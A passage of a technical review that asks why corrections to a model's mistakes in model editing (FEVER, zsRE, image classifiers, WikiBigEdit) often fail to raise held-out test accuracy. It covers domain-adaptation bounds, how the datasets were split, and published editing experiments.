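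Domain adaptation is the study of models that learn from one distribution, the source S, and are then used on another, the target T. Its best-known result limits how much worse the model can do on the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that every model h in a class H satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the model's error rates on the source and the target. The other two terms are:

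- d(S, T) is the divergence between the two distributions. For any two models in H, take the difference between how often they disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. The divergence is twice the largest such difference. (Its technical name is the HΔH-divergence.)
- λ is the smallest value that ε_S + ε_T can take for a single model in H. If no model does well on both distributions, λ is large.

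To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. By the definition of d, this rate exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most ½·d(S, T). Their disagreement on the source is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

The theorem covers tasks with two labels, so it applies to FEVER but not directly to the open-ended answers of zsRE. It allows the rule for labelling inputs to differ between the two distributions. To estimate the divergence from data, Ben-David and colleagues also assume independent samples from each distribution and a class H of limited flexibility (a finite "VC dimension"). They then add a term for sampling error.

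The bound gives an upper limit on test error if we take the edit set's population as the source, the test set's population as the target and the edited model as h. The source error has to be the error on fresh examples from the source population, because the error on the corrected examples is close to zero by design and would make the limit look far too low.

But the test error can stay the same or rise when the ceiling falls. Suppose the source error is 12%, half the divergence is 20% and λ is 5%, so the ceiling is 37%. If editing cuts the source error to 10%, the ceiling falls to 35%. A test error of 23% could stay where it was, or rise to 30%, without violating the theorem. The bound has no terms for repaired and broken answers, and it is the same for every model with the same source error.

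In practice, the ceiling on error is often too high to rule anything out. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory by training classifiers on reviews of one type of product and using them on reviews of clothing. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was above one half, the error rate of random guessing. They say their curves are not numerical estimates of the true error, though more distant types of product did give higher error, as the theory suggests.

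The problem is worse for neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, calculated four later bounds of this kind for networks that classified digits and X-rays. All four exceeded an error rate of 100% until the researchers used part of the training data to tighten them. They did not try to calculate the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, because finding the largest disagreement between any two networks is not feasible, and estimates of it tend to be too low. Estimating λ also requires labels from the target. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that if λ is too large, there is no guarantee.

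A test set has labels, so it is easier to measure the edited model's error directly. Counting repairs and breaks requires only the original and edited models' predictions on the same examples.

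## How the FEVER and zsRE splits were built

Huang and colleagues cite the original model's accuracy as evidence of a distribution gap between the edit and test sets. On FEVER, the model scored 88.3% on the edit set and 76.9% on the test set. On zsRE, it scored 47.9% and 23.1%. Published accounts of how researchers wrote and divided the examples help to explain these differences. The FEVER edit and test sets do come from different populations. The zsRE sets should cover the same topics, and their accuracy gap may instead arise because the model had already learned many of the edit set's facts in different wording.

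### Writing and dividing the FEVER claims

For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators wrote 185,445 claims from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. An annotator saw one sentence and wrote several claims from it, each stating a single fact about the page's subject. The annotator also wrote altered versions of these claims by paraphrasing or negating them, replacing something in them with a similar or dissimilar thing, or making them more general or more specific. In a separate step, annotators labelled every claim as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or impossible to settle from it.

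FEVER claims therefore come in families. One sentence about Shakira might yield "Shakira is a Colombian singer", "Shakira is a musician" and "Shakira is not a singer". *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a study of automated fact-checkers, sorted 100 FEVER training claims into 43 families and resampled whole families when estimating uncertainty. A random draw of 100 claims from the whole training set would contain few related claims, so this ratio doesn't show how large a typical family is. The 10,444 test claims that Huang and colleagues used also contain families, so chance differences between editors are probably somewhat larger than they would be with 10,444 unrelated claims.

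Thorne and colleagues kept all the claims written from any one page in the same split. The development and test sets therefore share no source pages with the training set. In a second paper, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task*, add that they balanced the development and test sets by randomly discarding claims from the larger classes. They left the training set unbalanced:

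| Split | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80,035 | 29,775 | 35,639 |
| Development | 6,666 | 6,666 | 6,666 |

Model-editing experiments use only the FEVER claims labeled "supported" or "refuted". Of these, 73% of the training claims and 50% of the development claims are supported, so a model that always answered "supported" would score 23 percentage points higher on the training set.

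### The version of FEVER used for editing

De Cao and colleagues, and later Huang and colleagues, took their FEVER claims from KILT, a collection of eleven datasets that Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) matched to a single snapshot of Wikipedia. This version has 104,966 training claims and 10,444 development claims. Huang and colleagues divided the training claims 80:10:10 between training, validation and editing, and tested on the development claims. They don't say how they chose the claims for each part. If they chose at random, the edit set, unlike the test set, has the same label mix as the original training data and shares many source pages with the new training set.

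KILT also changed the development set. It added claims from FEVER 2.0, a later collection of adversarial claims written to make fact-checking systems fail. Before filtering, the set had 14,119 claims, 787 more than the supported and refuted claims in FEVER's own development set. KILT then dropped 3,675 claims (26%) because their evidence did not closely match the newer Wikipedia text.

Therefore, probably at most 787 of the test claims (7.5%) are adversarial. If the model got half of them right, its accuracy on the rest would be 79.1%, versus 76.9% overall. Adversarial claims would then explain about 2 points of the 11-point gap between the edit set and the test set, or more if the model did worse than chance on them.

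The label mix in KILT's training set is less certain because Petroni and colleagues give totals but no counts by label. The set has 4,844 fewer claims than FEVER's supported and refuted training claims combined, even though they did not apply the evidence filter to it. The share of supported claims is between 71.6%, if all the missing claims were supported, and 76.2%, if all were refuted.

### How much the label mix can explain

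Suppose the edit set and the test set differ only in their label mix. The model then gets the same share of supported claims right in both sets (s), and the same share of refuted claims (t). With 73% of the edit set supported and 50% of the test set, its starting accuracies require

0.73s + 0.27t = 0.883

0.50s + 0.50t = 0.769

The second equation gives t = 1.538 − s. Substituting this into the first gives 0.46s = 0.468, so s is about 1.02. The model would have to get 102% of the supported claims right, which is impossible. If these shares are correct, the label mix cannot be the whole cause.

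But the margin is narrow. If more than 74.7% of the edit set were supported, which KILT's totals allow, s would fall below 100%. It would also fall below 100% if KILT's evidence filter had removed more supported than refuted claims and left the test set less than about 46% supported. At the upper limit of 76.2% supported in the edit set, the model would need to get about 99% of supported claims and 55% of refuted claims right.

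Even then, the model would be almost perfect on true claims and only slightly better than chance on false ones. That seems unlikely for a model that is given only the claim, without evidence. A milder bias towards "supported" is more plausible, since most of its training claims had that label. Each row below gives a test accuracy of 76.9%, and the last two columns show how the 73:27 mix would change accuracy on the edit set.

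| Accuracy on supported claims | Accuracy on refuted claims | Predicted edit-set accuracy | Points of the 11.4-point gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76.9% | 76.9% | 76.9% | 0 |
| 85% | 68.8% | 80.6% | 3.7 |
| 90% | 63.8% | 82.9% | 6.0 |
| 95% | 58.8% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| 100% | 53.8% | 87.5% | 10.6 |

The label mix could therefore explain a large part of the gap. Working out how much would require the original model's accuracy on supported and refuted claims separately in each set, but Huang and colleagues report only overall accuracy. The unweighted average of the two edit-set accuracies is the accuracy the model would have on that set if the labels were balanced. An average near 77% would mean that the label mix explains the whole gap, and an average near 88% would mean that it explains none of it.

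The label mix does not explain as well why the gain from editing did not carry over to the test set. Transformer-Patcher raised accuracy on incoming FEVER claims by 2.2 points and left test accuracy unchanged. If the two sets differed only in their labels, and if the average over the run is a fair guide to the final model, editing must have raised accuracy on supported claims by almost 5 points and lowered it on refuted claims by the same amount. But if the label mix explains nearly all of the original gap, accuracy on supported claims was already close to 100% and could not have risen that much. It could have if it started at 90%, but then the label mix explains only about half of the gap. The two sets therefore probably differ in some way besides their labels.

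### Pages shared with the training data

Shared pages are one possible explanation. If three other claims in the original training data come from the same page as an edit-set claim, a random 80:10:10 division has a 99% chance of putting at least one of them in the new training set. FEVER's own test claims share no pages with its training claims, because Thorne and colleagues divided the data by page.

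It is hard to predict how much this helps. A model trained on "Shakira is a Colombian singer" should be more likely to label "Shakira is a singer" as true. But it might also wrongly label "Shakira is not a singer" as true, because the wording is nearly the same.

Shared pages could also explain some of the reduction in the number of edits. Correcting one claim may also correct a paraphrase that comes later in the edit set, but FEVER's test claims include no versions of the corrected claims. A claim in a family of four has a 14% chance that at least one of its three relatives came earlier in the edit set. Earlier edits had corrected at least 18.9% of the original model's mistakes on FEVER by the time the model reached them, so families of four are too small to explain all of these corrections. Larger families might be enough, although many relatives are not paraphrases, and the model may have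 been right about them from the start.

A direct test would use a second edit set with the same label mix as the first but no pages in common with the training data. If the model also scored about 88% on this set, shared pages would not matter, while a much lower score would suggest that they do.

### zsRE and its relations

In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) built zsRE from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as relations, such as *spouse* or *occupation*, between things. Crowd workers wrote question templates for each relation, such as "Who did x marry?" and "Who is x married to?". After checking the templates, the researchers had 1,192 for 120 relations, about ten each. Filling in the names gave more than 30 million examples, in which the same fact can appear under many wordings.

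Their system read a sentence and picked out the answer, if the sentence contained one. They tested it on three kinds of unfamiliar question, using F1, a score that combines how many of its answers were right with how many of the available answers it found:

| What was new in the test | F1 |
|---|---|
| The person or thing in the question | 89% |
| The wording of the question | 83% (87% with familiar wording) |
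| The relation | 40% |

New relations were by far the hardest. The order of difficulty might be different for the model that Huang and colleagues edited, which answers from memory. It may never have learned the answer to a question about a new person, but it may already have learned the answer to a reworded question.

The KILT split follows the hardest of these tests, in which no relation appears in both the training and test data. Petroni and colleagues trained a large version of BART to answer from memory, and it got only 3.0% of the development questions right. De Cao and colleagues split the data again to avoid this extra difficulty, giving the training and test sets the same distribution. Their smaller BART scored 22.1%, and they attribute the improvement to the overlap in relations.

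Huang and colleagues took their edit set from the training side of this new division and their test set from the other side. They first removed questions with only one answer, but this is unlikely to have made the two sets very different, because it removed about 13% of the questions on each side. The edit and test sets should therefore cover the same relations in similar proportions. This makes a difference in topic unlikely, even though the original model was about twice as accurate on the edit set as on the test set.

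### Reworded questions

When De Cao and colleagues re-split the data, they also included all paraphrases of the questions. The training set grew from 147,909 to 244,173 questions, and the total across both sides of the split grew from 151,633 to 271,817, about 1.8 times the original.

This suggests another explanation for the accuracy gap, though it is an inference from the procedure and neither paper proposes it. If De Cao and colleagues divided the facts first and added the rewordings afterwards, all wordings of a fact would be on the same side of the split, and no test question would have a reworded version in the training data. But Huang and colleagues later took 2.5% of the training side, which already contained the rewordings, as their edit set. A random choice could put "Who is Angela Merkel married to?" in the new training set and "Who did Angela Merkel marry?" in the edit set. The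 model would then have trained on the answer to an edit question without seeing the question itself, so memorised answers could still explain the gap.

A rough calculation shows whether this effect could be large enough. The model got 56.6% of a sample of its own training questions right. Suppose it does equally well on edit questions that have a reworded version in the training set, and gets 23.1% of the others right, as on the test set. If w is the share of edit questions with a reworded version in training, then

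56.6w + 23.1(1 − w) = 47.9

so w would have to be about 74%.

De Cao and colleagues say that zsRE has paraphrases for 30% of the dataset. If they mean 30% of the original questions, about 61% of the questions in the enlarged dataset have at least one other version. Nearly all such questions in the edit set would have another version in the training set, and the predicted accuracy is 43.5%, which would account for about 20 of the 25 points. If they mean 30% of the enlarged dataset, the predicted accuracy is only 33%, which would account for about 10 points. Both predictions could be too low, because the model saw these facts several times in training and probably learned them better than average, or too high, because a new wording is harder than one the model trained on.

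Rewordings less easily explain why Transformer-Patcher had fewer mistakes to correct. Earlier edits had repaired at least 16.6% of its zsRE mistakes before the model reached them. But with 2.5% of the data chosen at random for the edit set, a question with three other versions has only about a 4% chance that one of them came earlier in that set. Most of the repairs must therefore have another cause. The model may have partly learned these facts from other wordings, so that it ranked the right answer just below a wrong one and a small change was enough to correct it. The test set would then contain fewer of these near misses. This is a guess, and the published results are not enough to test it.

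The explanation depends on how the data were divided. If the rewordings of each question were adjacent in the data file and Huang and colleagues took a continuous block, most versions of a question would be in the edit set and few in the training set. That would help explain the low number of edits, but not the high starting accuracy. If De Cao and colleagues added the rewordings before dividing the data at random, the test set would also contain reworded training questions, and the explanation would fail.

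Both teams released their code, so other researchers can check this explanation by grouping the questions by subject and relation, then counting how many edit questions and how many test questions have another version in the training set. Neither paper gives these counts, and the explanation remains unconfirmed. The validation set that Huang and colleagues took from the same data would not confirm it or rule it out, because that set would also contain reworded training questions.

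If the counts confirmed the explanation, the two sets would contain the same kinds of question and differ mainly in how many of the answers the model had already seen. The test set would then be the better measure of how the model handles facts it has not trained on. This would weaken Huang and colleagues' argument that a closer fit to the edited examples may be desirable.

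## Experiments that vary where the errors and the test data come from

Huang and colleagues measured each edited model on a single test set per task, so they could not separate the effect of the edits from that of the test data's source. A more informative experiment would correct a model's mistakes on one kind of data and then test it on several kinds, ideally including a matched held-out set of unseen examples from the same source as the mistakes. Several teams ran similar experiments between 2022 and 2024, mostly on models that are small or old by today's standards.

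### A stream of unfamiliar questions

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On Continual Model Refinement in Out-of-Distribution Data Streams*, trained a question-answering model on one dataset and then corrected its mistakes on others. The model was BART-base, which is about the size of the question-answering model that Huang and colleagues edited. They trained it on SQuAD, where each question comes with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer, so the model has to find the answer in the text but does not need to remember it.

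The trained model then received 100 batches of 64 questions. The first batch came entirely from SQuAD, but SQuAD's share shrank by a tenth of its previous value at each step and reached zero after about 40 steps. The other questions came from datasets the model had not trained on, including Natural Questions (real Google searches), HotpotQA, SearchQA and TriviaQA. One dataset supplied 80% of these unfamiliar questions in each batch, and that dataset changed between batches about half the time. After each batch, the editor received the questions the current model had got wrong, with their right answers, and updated the model before the next batch.

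Lin and colleagues tracked five measures:

- The error-fixing rate is the share of a batch's mistakes that the model gets right immediately after the update. It is the same as the success rate.
- Upstream knowledge retention is accuracy on a sample of the SQuAD data.
- Online knowledge retention is accuracy on a sample of questions from earlier batches.
- The cumulative success rate is the share of incoming questions that the model gets right before any correction. For a stream of s questions it equals 1 − E/s, so a high rate means few edits.
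- Knowledge generalization is accuracy on a matched held-out set, with new questions from the datasets that make up the stream.

The held-out questions appear to match the unfamiliar questions in the stream well. The unedited model got 31.3% of the held-out questions right, and its results on the stream imply that it got about 31% of the unfamiliar ones right.

### Gains on matched questions and losses on SQuAD

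The simplest editor in the comparison fine-tunes the model on each batch's mistakes. The others add a way to limit the harm to what the model already knows.

Regularization penalises changes to the weights, and its L2 form penalises changes to all weights equally. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes weights change less if they matter more to the model's predictions on earlier data. Its penalty is ½ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ′)², where θᵢ′ and θᵢ are the old and new values of weight i, and Fᵢ estimates how much those predictions depend on that weight.

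Replay mixes 32 stored examples from SQuAD and earlier mistakes into an update. Experience replay selects them at random. MIR makes a trial update and selects the examples whose loss rises most, while MaxLoss selects those whose loss is highest after the trial update.

The table shows one setting of each method. The first column is an average over the stream, and the other columns give results at the end of the stream.

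| Method | Mistakes fixed at once | SQuAD | Earlier batches | Incoming questions | Matched held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | – | 80.3% | 36.1% | 35.4% | 31.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 97.4% | 66.2% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 48.9% |
| L2 | 97.2% | 71.1% | 83.6% | 54.5% | 51.2% |
| EWC | 97.5% | 68.6% | 85.7% | 53.7% | 53.3% |
| Experience replay | 96.7% | 78.1% | 86.5% | 55.3% | 52.7% |
| MIR | 96.6% | 79.5% | 90.4% | 55.9% | 51.3% |
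| MaxLoss | 96.6% | 80.7% | 91.0% | 55.9% | 50.8% |
| MIR + L2 | 96.2% | 79.5% | 90.0% | 57.5% | 52.7% |

Every editor immediately fixed over 95% of mistakes and raised accuracy on the matched held-out set by at least 17 points. Held-out accuracy continued to rise as corrections accumulated. With EWC, it averaged 47.3% over the stream and finished at 53.3%. Retraining the original model once on all its mistakes, together with some SQuAD data, reached 56.2%, so the sequential editors got most of the gain available from these corrections.

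The results for fine-tuning depend heavily on the test set. The same corrections raised accuracy by almost 18 points on the matched questions and lowered it by 14 points on SQuAD, where at least 17.5% of the answers the model previously got right must have become wrong.

A distribution gap would produce this pattern, but so could a difference in starting accuracy. The unedited model got 69% of the matched questions wrong and only 20% of the SQuAD questions, so SQuAD had fewer errors to repair and more right answers to break. If fine-tuning had repaired 38% of the errors and broken 27% of the right answers on both sets, accuracy would have risen by 17.7 points on the matched questions and fallen by 14.2 on SQuAD, almost exactly the changes observed. Lin and colleagues report only accuracy, so the true repair and break rates are unknown.

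The replay methods show that accuracy doesn't have to fall when the errors and the test data come from different sources. MaxLoss raised matched accuracy by almost 20 points and left SQuAD accuracy slightly higher than before. Its corrections came from the same stream, but it also kept training on SQuAD examples.

Starting accuracy cannot explain the zsRE result. The model there began with 77% of the test answers wrong, so a repair rate of 38% and a break rate of 27% would have raised its accuracy by about 23 points. The kind of mistake probably matters more. A model trained only on SQuAD is likely to fail on many TriviaQA questions for the same few reasons, such as an unfamiliar style of question or passage, so learning to handle these on one question should help with others. A wrong answer on zsRE usually means that the model lacks a particular fact, and supplying it does little to correct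 other answers. The experiment shows that corrections can raise held-out accuracy when the mistakes have common causes that the test questions share, but it gives much less reason to expect the same from corrections to separate facts.

### Why regularization did best on unseen questions

EWC finished with the highest held-out accuracy of any sequential editor, but replay had a better overall score, which is the average of the last four columns of the table. At the end of the stream, this score was 65.3% for EWC and 69.6% for MaxLoss, a replay method. Replay has an advantage on two of the four columns because it continues to train on SQuAD and on mistakes from earlier batches.

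The same practice may also limit replay's accuracy on unseen questions. Lin and colleagues suggest that replay might hurt generalization and that regularization might preserve it in the long run, but they don't test why. One possible reason is that each replay update partly refits the model to examples it has already seen, whereas EWC stores no examples and only restricts how far the weights can move. Consistent with this, adding replay to EWC lowered held-out accuracy from 53.3% to 52.7%, and adding L2 to MIR raised it from 51.3% to 52.7%.

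These differences are small, however, and the main results don't include standard deviations, although each figure averages 40 runs. EWC also led only late in the stream. Averaged over the whole stream, its held-out accuracy was 47.3%, compared with 47.2% for experience replay and 47.9% for MIR with L2.

The comparison also reproduces the puzzle from the Transformer-Patcher experiment, in which the editor with fewer mistakes to correct finished with lower test accuracy. Over the 6,400 questions in the stream, MaxLoss had about 140 fewer mistakes to correct than EWC, but its final held-out accuracy was 2.5 points lower. The same holds for all eleven replay variants that Lin and colleagues tried: each had fewer mistakes to correct than EWC and lower final accuracy on the held-out set. (All eleven comparisons use the same EWC result, so they would all be weaker if that result happened to be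 high.)

Here the held-out questions came from the same datasets as the mistakes, so the two rankings can disagree even without a distribution gap between the edit set and the test set.

Timing is part of the reason, since edits are counted over the whole stream and EWC pulled ahead only towards the end. The order of the questions probably matters too. MaxLoss got roughly 54% of the unfamiliar questions in the stream right but averaged only 47% on the held-out set, even though the unedited model did about equally well on both. Each batch came mostly from one dataset, which often dominated the next batch as well, so a model could do well on incoming questions by adapting to the latest batch. The held-out set mixed all the datasets and gave no such advantage. The best editor can therefore differ between two sets that contain the same kinds of question, because the questions arrive in a different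 order.

### Edited image classifiers on altered images

Researchers can change test images in a controlled way, for example by blurring a photograph and keeping its label. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) did this in *Edit at your own risk* to test edited versions of three models: VGG16 (an older image classifier), a vision transformer (which processes an image as a sequence of patches), and CLIP (which learned from 400 million captioned images). The original task was to recognise objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

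Their edits targeted whole kinds of mistake. One classifier recognised vehicles on roads but often failed to recognise them on snow. The researchers replaced the roads in some training images with a snow texture, trained the model to process the original and altered images alike, and tested it on real photographs of vehicles on snow. They also generated 136 similar tasks by combining 17 parts of a scene, such as mountains, with 8 textures or styles, such as autumn trees. For CLIP, they used different tasks that it had originally done badly: reading handwritten digits, reading house numbers, and judging distances in driving scenes.

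The editing methods ranged from fine-tuning the whole model to "rewriting", which makes a tightly constrained change to the weights of one layer. Brown and colleagues used altered test data with 19 kinds of corruption, including blur and simulated weather, at five strengths. They also used ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and drawings of the same objects, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that other classifiers had got wrong.

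They define two penalties, where D is a validation set and D̃ is its altered version:

original-task penalty = Acc(edited model, D̃_orig) − Acc(original model, D̃_orig)

editing-task penalty = Acc(edited model, D̃_edit) − Acc(edited model, D_edit)

For the snow task, the original-task penalty would compare the two models on blurred ImageNet photographs of many subjects, such as dogs and furniture. The editing-task penalty would measure how much worse the edited model does when the photographs of vehicles on snow are blurred.

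All the editing methods made the models less accurate on altered images. Rewriting lost less accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images than fine-tuning a single layer did, at every strength of corruption. Brown and colleagues conclude that edits which change less of the model tend to preserve more of its robustness, but fine-tuning some single layers of CLIP harmed robustness more than fine-tuning the whole model.

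Neither penalty isolates the effect of a distribution gap. Suppose editing lowers accuracy from 76% to 73% on ordinary photographs and from 40% to 37% on blurred ones. The original-task penalty is then −3 points, even though the edit lowered accuracy equally on both. Subtracting the change on ordinary photographs would give the extra harm on blurred ones. Blur also makes images harder for any classifier, so the editing-task penalty would probably be negative even if the model's correction carried over to blurred images perfectly.

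The remedy that Brown and colleagues propose is to go only part of the way from the old weights W to the edited weights W′, using

(1 − α)W + αW′

with α between 0 and 1. Earlier researchers had done this after fine-tuning a whole model. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned one layer and interpolated only that layer, a method they call 1-layer interpolation. As α increased, accuracy on the editing task generally rose and accuracy on ImageNet fell. The trade-off curves bulged outwards, so an intermediate α could keep much of the gain for a smaller share of the loss.

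For digits and house numbers, interpolating the whole model gave a better trade-off between accuracy on the editing task and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs than changing a single layer. For distance estimation, changing one of the later layers could give higher task accuracy at the same ImageNet accuracy. On corrupted ImageNet images, some single layers kept more accuracy than whole-model fine-tuning on all three tasks, but for digits and house numbers they did so only when α was close to 1.

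Two features of the experiment probably inflate the edited models' reported accuracy slightly. Brown and colleagues kept the version of each edit that did best on the editing validation set, then reported accuracy on that same set. For the 136 generated tasks, some of the images used for editing also appeared, in corrupted form, in the ImageNet test data. They acknowledge this overlap, which was at most 1.04% of the validation images and averaged 0.215%.

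The experiment adds to the work on question answering by showing directly how accuracy on one kind of test data trades off against accuracy on the other. Moving α from 0 to 1 takes the model from its original accuracy on ImageNet to its highest accuracy on the edited task, with no new corrections. An editor's position on this curve depends partly on how strongly someone chooses to apply the edit, so two editors can differ in test accuracy simply because one was tuned more cautiously.

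### The same facts in a different kind of text

A test set can also cover the same facts as the edit set in a different form. In *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave a language model one simple statement per fact, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". They tested it on paragraphs that describe the country at length before naming its capital. All their evaluation text came from outside the distribution of the edits.

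They built or adapted six datasets of this kind, covering capitals, company chief executives, people and things that had become newsworthy since 2019, social stereotypes, gender bias in pronouns, and difficult grammar. The model succeeds when its probabilities meet a threshold. For capitals, it must give the right name at least 20% of the probability, since words such as "the" could also come next.

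To limit the harm an edit could do, Hewitt and colleagues also required that the edited model's average loss on ordinary web text exceed the original's by at most 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%. The table shows the average gain in success rate over the six datasets for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model with an initial success rate of 40.2%.

| Allowed increase in loss | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Sense fine-tuning |
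|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +11.5 points | +10.8 | +8.3 |
| 0.01% | +2.3 | +6.1 | +5.6 |
| 0.001% | 0.0 | +1.0 | +4.1 |

LoRA trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Sense fine-tuning uses a small Backpack, a language model that represents each word by several vectors for its different uses. It trains about ten of these vectors per example, and the researchers then add the resulting changes in word scores to GPT-J's scores.

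The gap between the edits and the test paragraphs was the same in every row of the table, but the gain from full fine-tuning fell from 11.5 points to zero as the limit tightened. Held-out accuracy can therefore fail to improve because an edit must leave everything else unchanged, even when the corrections are relevant to the test set.

How much an edit helps also depends on the information the editor receives. When Hewitt and colleagues gave plain sentences to MEMIT, a locate-then-edit method, it raised the language model Pythia-6.9B's success rate on capitals by only 2.7 points. When they used the same facts and test paragraphs but also marked which words named the subject, the gain was 21.0 points.

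On capitals, LoRA raised GPT-J's success rate from 42.8% to 53.9% under the middle limit, so it must have repaired at least 19% of the failures. No method clearly helped with the newsworthy people and things. In that dataset, the model learned from a paragraph that GPT-4 had written and then had to complete the opening of the Wikipedia article. The paragraph may not have contained the facts in the article, so this result is only weak evidence about the effect of changing the kind of text.

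These results are hard to apply to the zsRE puzzle for two reasons. Hewitt and colleagues did not test the models on unseen simple statements, so there is no matched score to show how much the change of form lowered performance. They also tested the facts they had taught, while almost all the questions in an ordinary test set concern facts that no edit mentions.

### New images with the same mistake

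In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring repairs and breaks separately. They collected images that a vision transformer trained on ImageNet got wrong and sorted them into 18 groups. Sixteen groups contain a total of 2,354 photographs from Flickr, with one type of confusion per group, such as volleyballs that the model took for basketballs. The other two contain AI-generated images, 860 in the style of oil paintings and 1,092 under stage lighting.

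To find mistakes efficiently, the researchers ran the model to be edited and a stronger version of the same network on a large set of unlabelled photographs, then selected the images on which the two models disagreed most. The stronger model provided a proposed label for each image, and two of the researchers checked it.

Each test edits the original model to correct its error on one image, then measures the edited model's accuracy on the rest of that image's group. This accuracy, the generalization rate, is the repair rate r for mistakes of the same kind, because the original model gets every image in the group wrong. To measure locality, the researchers used 2,071 images that the original model classified correctly, but by less than five percentage points over the next most likely label. The break rate b for these borderline images is one minus the edited model's accuracy on them.

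Most editors corrected the chosen image almost every time, but none achieved both high generalization and high locality. LoRA preserved the borderline answers but generalized poorly. Transformer-Patcher's generalization varied from one edited image to another. Two hypernetwork editors, including MEND, failed to preserve many borderline answers when they edited photographs, and they generalized poorly on the AI-generated images.

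Yang and colleagues' new method trains a network to choose which weights to change for each image. Changing fewer weights improved locality but reduced generalization, as it did for two other editors that select weights. The method gave the best trade-off between the two of all the methods tested, and it improved further when given two or three images from the same group. It also tended to choose similar weights for images in the same group and different weights for images in different groups. This supports the idea that a correction spreads when mistakes have a common cause, since the same part of the network seems to be involved in each mistake.

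These two rates can't be used directly in the formula for the change in accuracy. The group images share a specific confusion with the corrected image, so r is probably far higher on them than on a random sample of the model's errors. The borderline images are easier to break than most images the model gets right, so b is probably too high as well. Yang and colleagues chose them because most ordinary ImageNet photographs are too easy to reveal any damage. Their results show that one correction can repair unseen mistakes of the same kind, but not whether correcting the model on a volleyball image would help or harm its answers on the other 17 groups.

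### Court cases and facts that change over time

The experiments described so far make two sets differ by choosing datasets, altering images or rewriting text. In other work, the sets differ because their data come from different times.

In an early example from 2022, Hartvigsen and colleagues used the editor GRACE to correct a court-document classifier on newer Supreme Court cases, then tested it on older ones. When the classifier makes a new mistake, GRACE compares the internal activation for that case with those it has stored. If none is close, it adds a new entry. If a nearby entry has the same label, GRACE enlarges that entry's radius to include the new case, and if the label differs, it divides the space between them. A correction can therefore help a later case only if that case falls within an entry's radius and has the same label.

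The older cases could not show such a benefit, because the classifier already got 99% of them right and editing could raise that accuracy by at most one point. Accuracy had much more room to fall, so these cases are a good test of whether the model keeps its existing skill. Testing whether the corrections helped with newer cases would require unseen cases from 1992 to 2009, where the original accuracy was 55%.

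Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, used a much larger record of change. They compared successive copies of Wikidata from February to July 2024 and turned the facts that had changed or appeared into 506,035 questions, in eight time steps. Their benchmark, WikiBigEdit, has five sets of test questions:

- the updated facts themselves
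- the same questions in other words
- the same questions in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective
- questions that combine two updated facts
- questions about similar facts whose answers should stay the same

The experiments covered five language models with seven or eight billion parameters. ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates. WISE, which stores edited copies of some weights separately and switches between them and the originals, avoided collapse, but its accuracy fell back to its pre-editing level within 10,000 updates.

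Two general-purpose methods, retrieval and LoRA fine-tuning with partial merging, did better. Retrieval stores every updated question with its answer and shows the model the two closest matches to each new question. It was nearly perfect on the updates and scored 78.6% on the reworded questions and 66.2% on those in a character's voice. It barely helped on questions that combined facts, partly because it found both necessary facts only about 10% of the time. Partial merging adds each step's LoRA changes to the model with a weight of 0.25. Without merging, LoRA eventually did no better than the unedited model, and sometimes worse. With merging, it fell behind at first but overtook every specialised editor after about 100,000 updates. Partial merging is similar to the interpolation that Brown and colleagues used on image models, and the result suggests that the size of each change also matters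 over long runs of factual updates.

Retrieval also raised accuracy on the questions about similar facts, which come closest to a held-out set. Some of these facts may have been in the retrieval store, because Thede and colleagues drew them from both the changed and the unchanged parts of Wikidata. The retrieved examples may also have shown the model the form of answer the test required. The gain could also mean that updates help with facts that nobody edited, but the other two explanations are simpler.

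The questions for the next time step, which are already in the data, would make a better matched test set. They come from the same process, and the model has not yet received their answers. They also look similar in difficulty, since at every step between 80% and 85% of the questions were unsolved before editing. Measuring accuracy on them just before each update would show whether half a million real corrections make a model any better at facts it has not been taught. The main results instead cover questions from the current and earlier steps.

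### What recent sequential editors report

Work on sequential editing in 2026 still relies mainly on scores tied to individual edits. Ma and colleagues, for example, measure reliability, generality and locality. None of these is accuracy on unseen questions from the same source as the edits, so a model could score perfectly on all three without answering such questions more accurately.

Some recent papers report "out-of-distribution" results, but the term can refer to an unfamiliar editing task. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), for example, tests its editor, CoT2Edit, on changing the sentiment a model expresses about a subject. The table shows scores for some of the editors on the language model Llama 3 8B.

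| Editor | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 58.7 | 43.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 76.1 | 53.1 |
| LTE | 80.5 | 72.8 |
| CoT2Edit | 87.3 | 85.2 |

These results show that some editors handle a new kind of edit, and a long series of such edits, much better than others. They do not show whether the edits improved the model on anything else, because the scores still measure how well each editor makes the required changes. Longer runs have made tests of forgetting and collapse more demanding, but they have not included the matched held-out accuracy that Lin and colleagues reported in 2022.

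### Changing the source of the errors as well

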